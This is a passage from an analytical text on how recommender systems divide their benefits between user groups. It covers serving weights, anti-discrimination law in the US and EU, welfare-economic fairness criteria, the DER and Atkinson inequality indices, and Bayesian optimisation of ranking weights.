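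The harder problem is deciding who gets which weights.

### Weights chosen by demographic group

Giving women and men different serving weights is disparate treatment, because sex is a legally protected characteristic. US law distinguishes this from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Using the same weights for everyone can at most have a disparate impact, if those weights happen to suit men better.

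In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women do live longer on average. The law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, a woman who wants exciting postings could object if a site shows her realistic ones because most women prefer them.

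Both cases fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. A job site might count as an employment agency, while a film service would not. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
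2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact.

If a court applied this test to a job site, it could treat the site's serving weights as the practice. The alternative could be another set of weights that works as well overall and serves the harmed group better. A platform that finds such a set and does not use it may be creating evidence that can be used against it.

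The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give them low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It called the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, unconstitutional because they impose liability for unequal effects alone. In the office's view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Weights that raise total applications would probably pass that test easily.

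The opinion could also affect common weights a platform chooses to help a group. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it harms the group whose share falls. A platform that respects the no-loss condition could reply that no group has fallen below its baseline. A court might instead compare the majority's result with what it would have been under the weights the platform would otherwise have chosen.

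The opinion leaves the law unsettled. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain possible. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders call the opinion a risk to employers, presumably because an employer who relies on it can still lose in court. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance statement *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

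Meanwhile, federal agencies are changing their rules. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the law (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

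These changes leave the ban on disparate treatment intact. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that the ban protects members of majority groups on the same terms as everyone else. US law therefore gives platforms a reason to use the same weights for every group, and federal agencies now do less to make them check whom those weights harm.

LinkedIn allows demographic data only as a last resort. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues explain that when a model performs poorly for a non-demographic group, the standard remedy is to add group membership to the model's inputs. For a demographic group, engineers must first look for the cause, then try remedies that don't use demographic data, such as more balanced training data, a larger model or other features that explain the gap. If these fail, they may use demographic data in the least detailed way that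 works, and launch the change only if experiments show that its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

This procedure suits prediction errors, like those LinkedIn corrected by gender in "People Also Viewed". When two groups want different things, there may be no error to correct, and LinkedIn would have to justify separate weights for women and men as a product decision.

### Weights learned from behaviour

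A platform can avoid demographic labels by adapting the weights to each person's behaviour. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) writes the combined score of item $i$ as

$$s_i = F(e_i, u, c;\, \theta)$$

where $e_i$ is the list of predictions for the item, $u$ describes the user, $c$ is the context, such as the time of day, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the learned formula. The same predictions can then produce different rankings for different people.

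Such formulas have raised engagement in live tests. On a live-streaming service, *Pantheon* (2025) replaced a fixed formula with a personalised one, and the number of users who clicked on a stream rose by 0.518 to 1.671 percent in four parts of the service. Kuaishou's learned formula, *UniRec*, raised total watch time by 0.675 percent and active users by 0.189 percent, and no reported metric fell. The paper concludes that the system did not gain on one objective by losing on another, but this conclusion does not address groups of people.

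Meta's work shows more directly why different users may need different settings. Yun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding ML Decision*, describe an experiment with two changes to the mix of content. Each change helped one metric and hurt the other when everybody received it. Very active users responded better to the first change and less active users to the second, so the researchers assigned the changes by segment:

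| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First change for everyone | −0.049% ± 0.043 | +0.282% ± 0.074 |
| Second change for everyone | +0.036% ± 0.034 | −0.289% ± 0.073 |
| Best assignment by segment | −0.032% ± 0.057 | +0.350% ± 0.092 |

Yun and colleagues call the last row's effect on metric 1 neutral because its confidence interval, −0.089 to +0.025 percent, includes zero. But the interval also includes −0.049 percent, the effect they counted as a loss in the first row. In another, more convincing example, a targeted policy raised one metric by 0.832 percent, which was 76 percent of the gain from an untargeted change, and its effect on the other metric was −0.026 ± 0.034 percent. Across nine Meta products, the reported gains from such policies ranged from 0.011 to 0.37 percent.

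The system that finds these policies uses an AI agent to screen hundreds of candidates from each experiment. The agent cut the work from one or two weeks to one or two days, at about $3.75 a run. That weakens the practical objection that engineers cannot tune settings for many kinds of user. A remaining problem is that users change segments. When Meta divided users into four equal groups by one of its product features, about half had moved to a different group six months later. The system now rejects features this unstable because they would leave many users with settings meant for a different group.

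The Meta segments are based on activity, and neither the Meta results nor the others show whether women, older people or ethnic minorities gained. Learned formulas may also optimise the wrong thing. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble* trains its formula to rank well for every recorded action, from purchases to likes. But even if a formula predicts a person's likes well, we learn little about how much a like is worth to that person.

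New users are a further difficulty, because the platform has no behaviour to learn from. A common remedy is to start from the average and move towards the person's own data as it accumulates. Let $r$ be the number of clicks that one application is worth. The estimate for person $i$ is then

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{n_i\, r_i + m\, \bar{r}}{n_i + m}$$

where $n_i$ is the person's number of visits, $r_i$ is the estimate from their own behaviour, $\bar{r}$ is the average over all users, and $m$ is the number of visits for which the average counts. On the job site, $\bar{r}$ is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. A new member of the minority therefore gets weights that put the fashionable company first, because 4 is below the threshold of 4.5.

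If $m$ is 50 and the person's own data give the correct ratio of 8, the ranking changes after eight visits. But the site has shown this person only the fashionable company, where each visit has a 2 percent chance of leading to an application. Eight visits therefore have an 85 percent chance of producing no application, which leaves the site with little evidence that the person cares about applying. Newcomers thus tend to get the majority's weights, and those who leave early never get their own. A small group has a similar disadvantage in training, because errors on its members count only in proportion to the group's size.

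Behaviour can also act as a proxy for the missing group label. On the site where 80 percent of group 0 are nurses and 80 percent of group 1 are engineers, the system could learn separate weights for nurses and engineers. Most of group 0 would then get different weights from most of group 1, even though the system has no group labels. This helps if nurses really want something different, but does harm if the difference comes from the site's own past choices, for example if minority members have rarely applied because the site showed them only the fashionable company.

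Weights based on behaviour are easier to defend as neutral than weights based on sex or race. That defence is weaker if the platform chose a behaviour as a proxy for sex or race.

### Letting users choose

The job site could instead offer one setting for interesting postings and another for realistic ones. It would not need to guess anyone's preferences or group, and a woman who wants interesting postings could have them regardless of what most women prefer.

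The benefit of offering a choice depends on how many people use it. If a share $q$ of the minority switches to the realistic setting, the group's utility is $0.46 + 0.14q$. With 10 percent switching, it rises only to 0.474, compared with 0.60 if everyone switched. The platform can't assume that everyone else is content with the default, because some may not know about the setting or understand what it does. Those who switch may also differ from the rest, so their choices may not reflect what the whole group wants. The default is itself a set of common weights, and for most of the group it may matter more than the alternative.

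### Whether a group would prefer another's recommendations

Once people get different settings, a natural test is whether any group would rather have another group's. Economists and philosophers call a division envy-free if everyone likes their own share at least as much as anyone else's. For groups of users, this means

$$U_g(\alpha^{g}) \ge U_g(\alpha^{h}) \quad \text{for all groups } g \text{ and } h$$

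where $\alpha^g$ is the setting that group $g$ receives and $U_g$ is that group's utility. The test avoids the problem of units, because both sides use the same group's preferences. A platform can check it with an experiment that gives a random sample of each group the other group's setting.

Separate weights on the job site pass the test because each group does better with its own weights than it would with the other's. The minority gets 0.60 from its own weights and would get 0.46 from the majority's, while the majority gets 0.36 from its own and would get 0.30 from the minority's. Separate weights always pass if the platform's predictions are accurate and it chooses each group's weights to serve that group best. A failure would mean that the platform has misjudged what a group wants or chosen the group's weights for another purpose, such as revenue.

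Passing the envy-freeness test doesn't show that a group is well served, because the test compares what the group receives with what other groups receive, not with what it could have had. A site that uses the same weights for everyone always passes, because no group can envy weights it already has. The site that shows everyone the fashionable company therefore passes, even though the minority would be better off with the payroll job. A site also passes if retrieval has dropped every posting that would suit the minority.

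A group can be free of envy as a whole even if some of its members would do better with another group's weights. In the earlier example, the minority's average weight on applications was 8, but a quarter of its members had a weight of 2. Those members get a utility of 0.24 from their group's setting and would get 0.34 from the majority's. Applying the test to each person would reveal this, but it would require reliable estimates of individual utility.

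Swapping the groups' weights is more informative than swapping their items. A nurse has little use for an engineer's job postings, so a comparison of items will usually show no envy, even if the nurse's own postings are poor. Swapping weights shows what the nurse would see under the engineers' weights.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Hsu and colleagues cite this definition to support judging whole systems instead of single models. The definition covers a complete recommender, but it only determines what the Act applies to, not how a recommender must divide its benefits.

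The Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and for placing targeted job advertisements. A job site may well be high-risk, while a film service normally would not be. Providers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures against them.

Looking for such biases may require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, which EU data protection law generally bars companies from using. (Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, though ordinary data protection rules apply to them.) Article 10(5) of the original Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must also restrict access to the data,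 keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, began as a European Commission proposal to extend this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them. Even the proposed extension permits the use of sensitive data without requiring anyone to equalise utility. The exception suits an occasional audit of common weights much better than permanent weights for each ethnic group, which would require each user's ethnicity label at every visit.

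Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some criteria count more than others. A platform that offers several settings must let users switch between them easily at any time, but the article does not require it to offer more than one. Article 38 covers very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess a person's interests or behaviour.

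Very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to the right to non-discrimination (Articles 34 and 35). The Act mentions adjusting a recommender as one way to reduce them. A loss for one group could be relevant to this assessment, but the Act sets no standard of equal utility and does not require separate weights.

### Where common weights remain necessary

Personalisation can remove a conflict only if the platform can lawfully tell apart the people who want different things. In the two-ad example, only the demographic label separates the groups. A site that is not allowed to use that label has to choose one set of weights for both groups, unless users state what they want.

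New users and people who never open the settings also need a default. So do people in the EU who choose a very large platform's option without profiling. Recommendations under that option can still use a search query or the time of day, but not a history of the person's interests.

Even a fully personalised formula shares its parameters $\theta$ across all users. They are trained on everyone's data, and engineers decide what that training should maximise. Meta's method likewise searches for the best policy for each segment using a given set of metric weights that is the same for every segment. Personalisation reduces the conflict, but somebody still has to decide how much a gain for one group should count against a loss for another.

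## What it means for a gain to be fairly shared

Switching everyone on the two-ad job site from ad B to ad A raises average utility from 0.30 to 0.44 but lowers the minority's from 0.30 to 0.20. A real site has far more than two items to show, so it can usually divide a gain in several ways. Suppose the site now shows ad B, and engineers have found five settings that could replace it:

| Setting | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worse-off group |
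|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| P | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.440 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.380 | 0.30 |
| V | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.356 | 0.34 |
| R | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.330 | 0.33 |
| T | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

P is ad A for everyone, and the other four settings are invented. A team that wants the highest average will launch P. A team that wants the highest average that meets the no-loss condition will launch Q. V is best for the worst-off group. A team that cares only about equality can launch R or T, or keep the baseline. It needs a second criterion, such as the average, to have a reason to reject T. All of these rules except the no-loss condition assume that the two groups' utilities are on a common scale.

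Economists and philosophers argued about such rules long before recommender systems existed, and most of their arguments carry over.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Suppose a person must choose a setting without knowing which group they will belong to. P gives them an 80 percent chance of 0.50 and a 20 percent chance of 0.20, so their expected utility is 0.44, the highest of any setting. Arrow (1973) explains in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi defended maximising average utility in this way. Their argument holds only if the utilities already reflect people's attitudes to risk. The job site's figures are weighted counts of clicks and applications, so a cautious person might still prefer V, which gives them at least 0.34 in either group.

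Another defence of P doesn't require a common scale. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped bread buyers but harmed landowners. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, stresses that the compensation is only a theoretical possibility. P would easily pass this test if utility could be transferred like money. Averaged over all users, the majority's gain is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 and the minority's loss is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, so an eighth of the gain would cover the loss.

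The minority would still be at 0.20, because nobody actually compensates it. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, admitted that reforms had usually gone ahead without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He urged economists to judge each reform together with a way of compensating the losers, and to count the cost of the compensation itself, though he did not think losers always deserve it. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that Vilfredo Pareto thought compensation should count only if someone carries it out, although some historians credit him with the hypothetical version of the test.

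A job site has a further problem, because users cannot transfer good recommendations to each other. The site can compensate the minority only by moving to another setting, which changes what it shows. Moving from P to Q restores the minority to 0.30. Averaged over all users, the minority's gain is 0.02 and the majority's loss is 0.08, four times as large, so the overall average falls from 0.44 to 0.38.

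The test can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test if the change yields more of one good and less of another. New serving weights that increase clicks but reduce applications are a change of this kind.

The minority loses under P because it cares about applications, so further steps towards clicks would hurt the same people again. A platform that launches thousands of changes therefore can't assume that the losers from one will gain from the next, as it could if losses fell at random.

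### A baseline that somebody chose

Hicks compared adding up people's satisfaction to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. A change that helps some people and harms nobody can be judged without adding their satisfaction together, and Hicks considered it an improvement from any point of view. This is the strongest argument for the no-loss condition. The minority has no grounds to object to Q on its own account, whatever scale the platform uses.

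Q, V and R all meet the condition. Q has the highest average of the three, but the majority receives the entire gain. Hsu and colleagues wanted to prevent a disproportionate gain for the majority combined with a drop for the minority, and Q avoids only the drop. A platform could require more, for example that every group gain at least 5 percent, which means reaching at least 0.315. That would rule out Q and leave V with the highest average.

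The condition also protects the baseline, whatever it is. Suppose that years ago, after long tuning for the average, the site launched setting P. P is now the baseline, and every other setting in the table would lower the majority's utility, so the minority's utility must stay at 0.20. Hicks mentions in a footnote that some optimal arrangements cannot be reached from a given starting point without somebody losing, even though they are just as optimal as the ones that can.

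In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit (1995) discusses why a starting point might deserve such protection. He imagines people who are about to share some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters the resources unequally. Those who believe only that people must distribute fairly have no reason to correct the result, because no agent caused it or showed favouritism. Parfit adds that it is now hard to defend the assumption that the status quo is privileged. A platform could not call its distribution an accident in any case, because its engineers chose the serving weights.

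If the platform updates the baseline after every launch, the order of launches also matters. Once Q is live, V breaches the condition because the majority would fall from 0.40 to 0.36. Once V is live, Q breaches it because the minority would fall from 0.34 to 0.30. How the two groups share the gain may therefore depend on which idea an engineer happened to test first. Measuring every change against the baseline from one fixed date removes the effect of launch order but keeps any injustice that existed on that date.

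### How much priority the worst-off group deserves

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing rules without knowing who they would be, but concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. This rule, known as maximin, leads to V. In Arrow's account, Rawls has two reasons for it. A person's entire life is at stake, which justifies great caution, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance of ending up in each position. Both reasons are weaker on a job site. The chance of belonging to the minority is known to be 20 percent, and less is at stake in a page of recommendations than in an entire life, though missing a good job can matter a great deal. Arrow also points out that Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for separate decisions about who gets what. The principles therefore give V indirect support at most.

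Absolute priority for the worst-off can impose large losses on everyone else. Arrow notes that under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who remain better off. Society would have to adopt medical procedures that barely keep some patients alive, with little satisfaction, even if this reduced everyone else to poverty. On the job site, if another setting gave the majority 0.90 and the minority 0.339, maximin would still rank V higher, so each majority member would forgo 0.54 to give each minority member 0.001. Harsanyi concluded in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the rule would lead to absurd decisions.

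Rawls answered that such cases do not arise in practice, because improving the prospects of the better-off also improves those of the worst-off. Arrow thought this plainly false and gave the example of cutting both taxes on the rich and welfare payments to the poor. He added that if Rawls were right, maximising the average and helping the worst-off would lead to the same policies. In the move from the baseline to P, these two goals favour different choices.

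Parfit describes a milder position, the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, a large enough gain for the better-off can still outweigh a loss to the worse-off. Going from Q to V takes 0.04 from each majority member and gives 0.04 to each minority member. Because the majority is four times as large, V is better only if a benefit to a minority member counts at least four times as much. The same factor applies to going from P to Q. Fourfold priority seems easier to justify there, where the minority starts at 0.20 and the majority at 0.50, than between Q and V, where the minority starts at 0.30 and the majority at 0.40. Parfit says that the view does not fix the amount of priority, so people have to use their judgement.

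The worst-off group may contain few of the worst-off people. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested recommenders built on language models in *Stairway to Fairness*, measuring inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score. On MovieLens, one model's Gini index was 0.13 between 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.71 between individuals. Some of the inequality between individuals is due to chance, because each person's score depends on a few films held back for testing. Still, helping the lowest-scoring group would miss many of the people the system serves badly.

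Small groups can make the rule useless. Rampisela and colleagues divided 523 people in a dataset of job applications into 36 groups with a median size of seven. The worst quarter of groups had an average score of zero in all eight runs, so comparing those averages could not reveal which recommender was better for these groups.

### Equality and levelling down

Parfit calls people who think inequality is bad in itself telic egalitarians. To show the appeal of their view, he imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other. Half the people could be at 100 and half at 200, or everyone could be at 140. The first arrangement has the higher average, but many people would choose the second. Envy and domination can't explain that choice, because the two halves have no contact, so perhaps inequality itself is bad. The Priority View could also explain the choice, since the people at 100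 are worse off than anyone in the second arrangement. Users of a recommender are in a similar position, because they rarely see what other people get. However, a group that keeps getting worse job postings may still fall behind in pay, and this harmful effect of inequality doesn't depend on envy.

If inequality is bad in itself, T is better than Q in one respect, even though everyone is worse off in T. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. In one of his examples, blinding everyone who can see would remove an inequality without helping anyone who is blind, and it is hard to believe that this would be an improvement in any way.

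Most egalitarians also value people being better off, so they can rank T below Q overall. They can also accept small inequalities. In Parfit's example, most of them would prefer a world with half the people at 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150. They would likewise prefer V to R, because V gives both groups more. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory must also be right about which facts make an outcome better, not just reach a sensible overall verdict. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. Whoever is right, a platform that only minimises an inequality index takes a position that even committed egalitarians reject.

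Other egalitarians, whom Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, object to unfair treatment rather than to unequal outcomes as such. They can hold that there is reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off. That view gives a reason to prefer V to Q but no reason to prefer T.

Levelling down also happens in experiments. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (Zhang, Fang and Sun, 2027; preprint October 2026) tests AFRL, a method that removes information about sensitive attributes from a model's representation of each user. On MovieLens, with one type of model, AFRL cut a measure of disparity between comparable users from 0.248 to 0.129, the lowest of any method tested. But accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.395 to 0.138, and results cannot differ much when nearly all of them are poor.

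### Better service for those who contribute more

Zhang and colleagues propose a different standard, in which the quality of the recommendations people receive tracks how much their data help to train the models. People who contribute similar amounts should get similar quality. Between groups,

$$C_g < C_h \;\Rightarrow\; M_g \le M_h$$

where $C$ is a group's average contribution and $M$ is the average quality it receives. The contribution score averages three standardised figures: how many interactions a person has, how well the model fits them, and how strongly they push the model's parameters during training.

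A version of this idea is also popular outside computing. Arrow writes that many people believe, without much reflection, that individuals are entitled to what they create, and that he had trouble persuading economics students that this was not self-evident. He sided with Rawls, who treated talents as a common asset.

The case that Zhang and colleagues make rests on incentives. Suppose $N$ identical users each contribute an amount $c$ of data, and total accuracy $A(Nc)$ rises with the data at a diminishing rate. If all users share the benefit equally, each gets only $1/N$ of the improvement that their own extra data bring. If benefits are proportional to contributions, an extra unit of data also earns the contributor

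$$\frac{N-1}{N} \cdot \frac{A(Nc)}{Nc}$$

so everyone contributes more and accuracy rises. The mathematics is correct, but higher accuracy does not guarantee that users are better off, because contributing has a cost. Take two users, accuracy equal to total data to the power 0.1, and a cost of $c^2/2$ each. Moving from equal to proportional sharing raises accuracy from 0.89 to 1.01, while each user's benefit after costs falls from 0.43 to 0.36. They compete for shares of a total that barely grows. The experiments could not test the incentive itself, because they used recorded data and the people in the records could not respond.

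The rule excludes very little when applied to the five settings. If the majority contributes more, all five pass, including P and T. If the minority contributes more, only R and T pass. The rule depends only on the order of the groups, not on the size of the gap or what anyone had before.

The contribution score may also repeat a model's failures. One of its three parts is higher for people whose behaviour the model already fits well. A group that the model fits poorly therefore gets a lower score, and the rule permits worse service for it. Zhang and colleagues present the idea as an addition to the protection of demographic groups, not a replacement. They also say that low contribution should never push service below a reasonable floor, since people may have little data because they are new, have limited access or value their privacy. But their training objective has no term for a floor,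 only terms for accuracy, the order of groups and equality within groups.

In most comparisons, their method scored higher than its rivals on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness, usually with similar accuracy. But that measure can favor a method that gives up too much accuracy for fairness. On Amazon office-product data, their method scored 0.85 for the match between contribution and quality and 0.10 for accuracy, while a rival scored 0.40 and 0.23. The combined measure still rated their method slightly higher.

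### DER and the Atkinson index on the five settings

LinkedIn's two indices turn ideas about equality into numbers that a platform can compute for every A/B test. For $k$ groups with average outcomes $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, Friedberg and colleagues define DER as

$$D = \frac{k}{k-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j} - \frac{1}{k} \right)^2$$

With two groups this simplifies to

$$D = \left( \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\mu_1 + \mu_2} \right)^2$$

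Group size has no effect, so a small minority counts as much as a large majority, which corrects the main weakness of the average.

The Atkinson index compares individuals and needs no group labels. For people with outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i x_i^{\,1-\varepsilon} \right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n} \sum_i x_i} \qquad (\varepsilon \ne 1)$$

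where $\varepsilon$ expresses how much the person making the decision dislikes inequality. Multiplying the average by $1 - A_\varepsilon$ gives an adjusted welfare figure. It is the equal outcome for everyone that the decision-maker would consider just as good as the actual distribution. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the figure is the ordinary average. As $\varepsilon$ grows, it approaches the outcome of the worst-off person, so the index is one way of stating how much priority they get.

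If every member of a group receives the group's average, the five settings score as follows:

| Setting | DER | Adjusted welfare, ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| P | 0.184 | 0.385 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Q | 0.020 | 0.375 | 0.369 | 0.366 |
| V | 0.001 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| R | 0 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| T | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

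By DER, T is better than Q, although T harms everyone and Q harms no one. An alert that watches for a rise in DER would flag a move from the baseline to Q and ignore a move to T. An optimiser with DER as its only goal would be just as blind. The thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* warns that researchers often adopt fairness measures without knowing which outputs earn the best score. For DER, the best scores include any equally bad service for all groups, as long as someone gets something. (If every group's average is zero, the formula divides by zero.)

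DER can also improve when the leading group gains more than the other group. In an example from Friedberg and colleagues, one group accounts for 60 percent of job views and the other for 40 percent. A change whose benefit splits 55 to 45 in the leading group's favor lowers DER from 0.04 to 0.03. They count this as an advantage because the shares move closer to parity.

Adjusted welfare avoids levelling down, since T scores below the baseline at every level of aversion. But it allows the majority's gain to pay for the minority's loss. At an aversion of 4, P scores

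$$\left( 0.8 \times 0.5^{-3} + 0.2 \times 0.2^{-3} \right)^{-1/3} = 0.317$$

which is still above the baseline's 0.300. At 5 it scores 0.292, so the baseline is better. The switch comes at about 4.6.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues offer a way to judge how extreme such a number is. A manager imagines a company that expects a million sessions a week, 95 percent of them from one half of its users. Engineers can change the split to 70/30, but the total will fall, and the manager names the lowest total they would accept. A manager who would go down to about 750,000 sessions has an inequality aversion of 0.5, and one who would go down to about 476,000 has an aversion of 1. To reject P, a manager would have to be willing to go down to about 169,000, a loss of more than four fifths of the sessions. Few managers are likely to be that averse.

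An aversion of 1 or more also poses a technical problem, because a single user with an outcome of zero reduces adjusted welfare to zero, and many LinkedIn members do nothing in a given week. Saint-Jacques and colleagues checked their formula for the index's variance at aversions from 0.01 to 0.99. At an aversion of 0.99, P scores 0.417 over these groups, far above the baseline.

Therefore, neither index enforces the no-loss condition. To rule out losses, a platform has to compare each group with its own baseline. It can then use an index to choose among the settings that pass.

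### What LinkedIn's simulated alerts compared

In LinkedIn's simulated A/B tests, Friedberg and colleagues compared DER alerts with a more direct approach, which tests for differences in group lifts (the effects of a change on each group) using the same Bonferroni correction. Both methods detected about the same number of real differences, but the direct approach had a false discovery rate of 80.9 percent, compared with 0 percent for DER. The researchers call the direct approach essentially unusable.

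The simulated data may have favoured DER. In the simulation, a change without a special group effect multiplies both groups' averages by the same factor. Suppose men average 10 job views and women 5, and a change raises both by 10 percent. The groups' shares stay the same, so DER does too. But men gain 1.0 view and women 0.5, and a test of absolute effects will correctly find that these differ. In the simulation, this would count as a false discovery, but it is an error only if fairness concerns relative rather than absolute gains.

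This explanation fails if the lifts in the comparison were percentages, as they are in the rest of the paper. Both groups would then gain 10 percent, and a sound test with a Bonferroni correction would almost never raise an alarm. An alarm rate of 80.9 percent would suggest that the test underestimated the uncertainty. Friedberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which tests of this kind gave too many false positives, often with data that vary over time, but their simulation has no time dimension. Either way, the result does not show that DER beats a correctly built test of group effects. The paper's published code also assigns users to the two groups with equal probability, so the simulation reveals little about small minorities.

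DER's alerts are least reliable when the groups start out equal. They rely on a normal approximation in which the variance of DER is proportional to $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$. When the groups are exactly equal, this variance is zero and the approximation fails. Friedberg and colleagues acknowledge this but say that exact equality is unusual in practice. In a real sample the two averages will differ slightly, so the alert still produces a result, but its error rate is wrong. If the groups are truly equal in both arms, and the arms are the same size, the test statistic varies only half as much as it should. A test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time then gives them about 0.01 percent of the time.

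The DER test raises fewer false alarms, but it is also less sensitive. When a change opens a gap between groups that were equal before, as P does, the DER test needs about twice as many users to detect the gap as a test of the unsquared ratio $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)/(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$.

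## Choosing the system's weights with Bayesian optimisation

Before a platform can choose between settings like P, Q and V, it has to find them. Engineers don't know in advance how each set of serving weights would affect each group, so they have to test weights on live users, and they can run only a limited number of tests.

### Why engineers tune weights by trial

Training a scoring model relies on the gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Software calculates the gradient and then moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Serving weights have no useful gradient. On the two-ad site, lowering the click weight from 0.50 to 0.45 doesn't change which ad people see, because ad A still has the higher total, but lowering it past 0.40 changes what everybody sees. With many users and items, these jumps happen at different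 points and the average moves more smoothly, but each person's result still comes from sorting a list and cutting it off. According to *AgenticRecTune*, which tunes Google's Discover feed, these steps rule out standard gradient methods.

Each setting therefore needs a live test, which may take a week or longer, according to Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018). The results are also noisy. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) reports that measurement error at Facebook is about as large as the effects the tests are meant to find.

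Trying every combination is impractical. A platform with ten outcomes has nine ratios to set, and three values for each make 19,683 combinations. Testing 100 at a time, for a week each, would take almost four years.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide which setting to try next. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes it as suited to problems with up to about 20 adjustable numbers and at most a few hundred trials. By 2018 Facebook had used it in dozens of tuning experiments, and LinkedIn had used it to tune its feed and notifications.

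### Predicting the result of an untested setting

The method needs a statistical model that predicts how untested settings would do. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives every setting a best guess and a standard deviation around it. It assumes that similar settings have similar results, and a function called the kernel states how similar. A common kernel is

$$k(\alpha, \alpha') = s^2 \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert \alpha - \alpha' \rVert^2}{\ell^2} \right)$$

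Here $\lVert \alpha - \alpha' \rVert$ is the distance between two settings, $s$ is how far results typically stray from the starting guess $m$, and $\ell$ controls how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. After $n$ tests with results $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ and noise variance $\tau^2$, the prediction for a setting $\alpha$ has mean and variance

$$\mu_n(\alpha) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma_n^2(\alpha) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}$$

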